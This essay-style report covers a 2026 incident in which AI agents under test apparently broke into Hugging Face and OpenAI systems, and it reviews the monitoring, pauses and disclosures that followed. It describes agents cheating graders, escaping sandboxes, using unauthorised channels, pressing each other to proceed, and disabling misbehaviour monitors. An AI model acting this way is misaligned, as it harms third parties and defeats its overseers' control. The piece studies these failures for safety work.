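The test that led to the attack asks a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that got stuck began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. An internal research model did most of this, though agents running on GPT-5.6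 Sol took part.

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm three days later, 11 days after the agents got back online. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers called this the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought "rogue" was the wrong word. He said the system did what people had asked it to do, and "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Both descriptions can be right, because an agent can get out of control without rebelling. Cheating to earn a reward is also one of the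 main concerns of people who treat safety as a research problem.

### Why nobody stopped it

Much of OpenAI's explanation would be familiar to an industrial accident investigator. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and it used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting such behaviour. But the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing that an ordinary monitor would have had a good chance of catching them.

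OpenAI also ran the tests without protections that customers' versions have, to find out what the models could do without them. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

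$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An engineer could act on all of this without a theory of how models generalise. The lab can monitor every test, and it can remove the impossible tasks or give agents a safe way to stop. It can also fix the communication problem, which resembles one the Columbia investigators found, by making sure that a warning like the one in late May reaches whoever can shut the system down.

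The failed repair in early July has a precedent too. After a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air in January 1954, engineers didn't know why, so they modified the parts they suspected. Flights resumed in March, and another Comet broke up little more than two weeks later. Investigators didn't discover that the metal was failing from fatigue until after that second crash, when they put a whole fuselage under repeated pressure in a water tank. OpenAI's security team likewise closed the security hole it knew about, but the agents found another because they still had the same reasons to look.

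### Why the agents did it

Those reasons are the best evidence for the research view. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. It had trained its models to cooperate on a shared task using a tool made for that purpose. Some then used channels nobody had given them to cooperate with agents on other tasks, which they had not been trained to do. OpenAI found that severe cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

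Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also increased during training, and training reinforced them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original through a flaw in the test and copied it. The agent, which had briefly considered whether this was allowed, received a high reward.

Most of the agents had already cheated their way to the correct answer and had no need to attack Hugging Face. But some had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so agents kept up the attack for days without improving their scores. A team doing a hazard analysis might well list the risk that an agent looks up the answer, but it would need a lot of imagination to foresee that an agent that already has the answer would attack another company to satisfy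 a check that doesn't exist.

The agents also changed each other's behaviour. One paused after recognising that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if somebody with authority had approved. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing one agent at a time might have caught any of these behaviours, but it would not have shown how the agents influenced each other.

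So the engineering view better explains why the attack went on for so long, while the research view better explains why it began. The first may matter more in practice, since a monitor could have stopped the agents before anyone understood them. But monitoring depends on being able to read what models are thinking, and in both incidents the models wrote down their intentions. Astra is already harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a lab that relies on monitoring needs research into how long it will keep working.

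### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI was still investigating the attack when it got the test results that led to its 7 August warning about Astra. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the slowdown that followed the warning may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

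On 18 August, OpenAI explained how the two events had changed its pace. Headlines mentioned a two-week pause in training, but OpenAI had stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

| Work | How long it stopped |
|---|---|
| Models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | From just after the attack; a limited way to run code returned fairly quickly, and the rest case by case |
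| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Work with Astra that didn't meet the new security rules | From 7 August; a significant number of jobs still on hold on 18 August |

The two-week pause fits the engineering view because OpenAI knew what it wanted to do: secure its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. The hold on the largest run is different because OpenAI first wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs. OpenAI didn't say in its August statements how much evidence would be enough, and a lab can't schedule that kind of wait the way it schedules a repair.

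OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure systems first. It also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. This is a considerable amount, and it is better protected than the Superalignment team's budget was, because monitoring is a required part of the work and nobody has to request the compute every quarter. The compute is for catching bad behaviour, and research into the causes of that behaviour still needs its own budget.

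### The cost of slowing down alone

OpenAI wrote that the new security had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also had a commercial reason to release Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI could therefore sell the same ability that made Astra dangerous, although it at first planned to give only a handful of partners access to the most advanced form.

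Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance group The Future Society, thinks a company in this position can't be trusted to police itself for long. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, he said even restaurants face tighter oversight than AI. He argued that if OpenAI keeps slowing down while its rivals don't, it risks being "replaced by Anthropic", so a pause has to cover the whole industry. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking governments and companies to set the pace of AI development together.

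OpenAI now argues for something similar. Its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for labs to act together and for governments to change the incentives. A company that has just slowed down benefits if its competitors have to do the same, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Kahn (2026) noted that Anthropic temporarily paused some of its own training in August. This is a small counterexample to Moës, since one lab's pause didn't simply hand the lead to the other.

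### The new safeguards and what got past them

OpenAI's technical report on the attack divides the company's response into security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Only the alignment work is meant to change what models are inclined to do. OpenAI is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task even when they come across passwords or persuasive agents. It now also grades how a model completed a task, and rewards the model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for help or stopping.

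This training targets the specific behaviour that caused the attack, so it could have the same weakness that Anthropic found when it trained Claude on dilemmas like those in its tests. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one, and says it wants methods that also work against unforeseen kinds of misalignment.

To contain its strongest models, OpenAI rebuilt the environments where it trains and tests them to work offline, then had its own models attack those environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the attacking models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. The agents in July had also got online and exchanged messages. The tests are meant to find such holes, and it is much better for OpenAI's own testers to find them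 than for Hugging Face to. But OpenAI was still finding new versions of a known failure after three months of work on it.

Rao (2026) reported on 21 October, in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, that agents had switched off parts of the system meant to detect their misbehavior.

The monitoring system that OpenAI described a week later works in layers. Simple detectors look at a model's internal activity, and anything suspicious goes to an AI reviewer, then to AI investigators and finally to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways to check that the system works. Recorded incidents test whether it catches failures that have already happened, and simulated attacks test whether it catches failures that somebody has thought of. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic. These audits are the most likely to find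 a failure that nobody imagined, so they matter most if the research view is right.

In November, OpenAI put the pieces together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for three stages of a model's life:

- During research, the lab contains models in sandboxes.
- When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and watches it closely.
- After release, it protects against both misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

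Two of the three stages come before release, when both incidents happened. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place offline and that the job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output has to end within 35 seconds.

Human review is slower than the automatic stop. Under the rules from August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The whole process could take an hour, which is far shorter than the 11 days in July but still a long time for agents that can work together on many machines. The automatic stop avoids this delay only for a connection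 to the internet, the one event OpenAI has defined in advance, and staff still have to judge anything less clear.

### How much outsiders can see

Readers can compare the two views on these incidents because OpenAI published so much. It released dates, passages from the agents' reasoning and embarrassing facts such as the missed warning in May. METR and Redwood Research also published a separate investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which also covers the summer's reorganisation, credits OpenAI's disclosure for what regulators and reporters know about the incidents.

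In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an outside testing company. That may well be correct, but it explains only how the model got access to the internet. A comparison with OpenAI's case would need to explain why the model then attacked somebody.

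OpenAI was only partly open about what happened. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first, and executives elsewhere were demanding an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the incident two days after the company admitted its role. When the technical reports came out in August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, revealed that the company had kept quiet about a related incident.

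Nine days after Collins's article, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and published six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally, which might have helped the team that noticed the agents in May.

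The number of incidents a lab reports depends on how many it has, how many of them it notices and how many it chooses to publish. Ranking labs by this number would now probably put OpenAI near the bottom. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is voluntary, so the company still decides how many incidents to publish.
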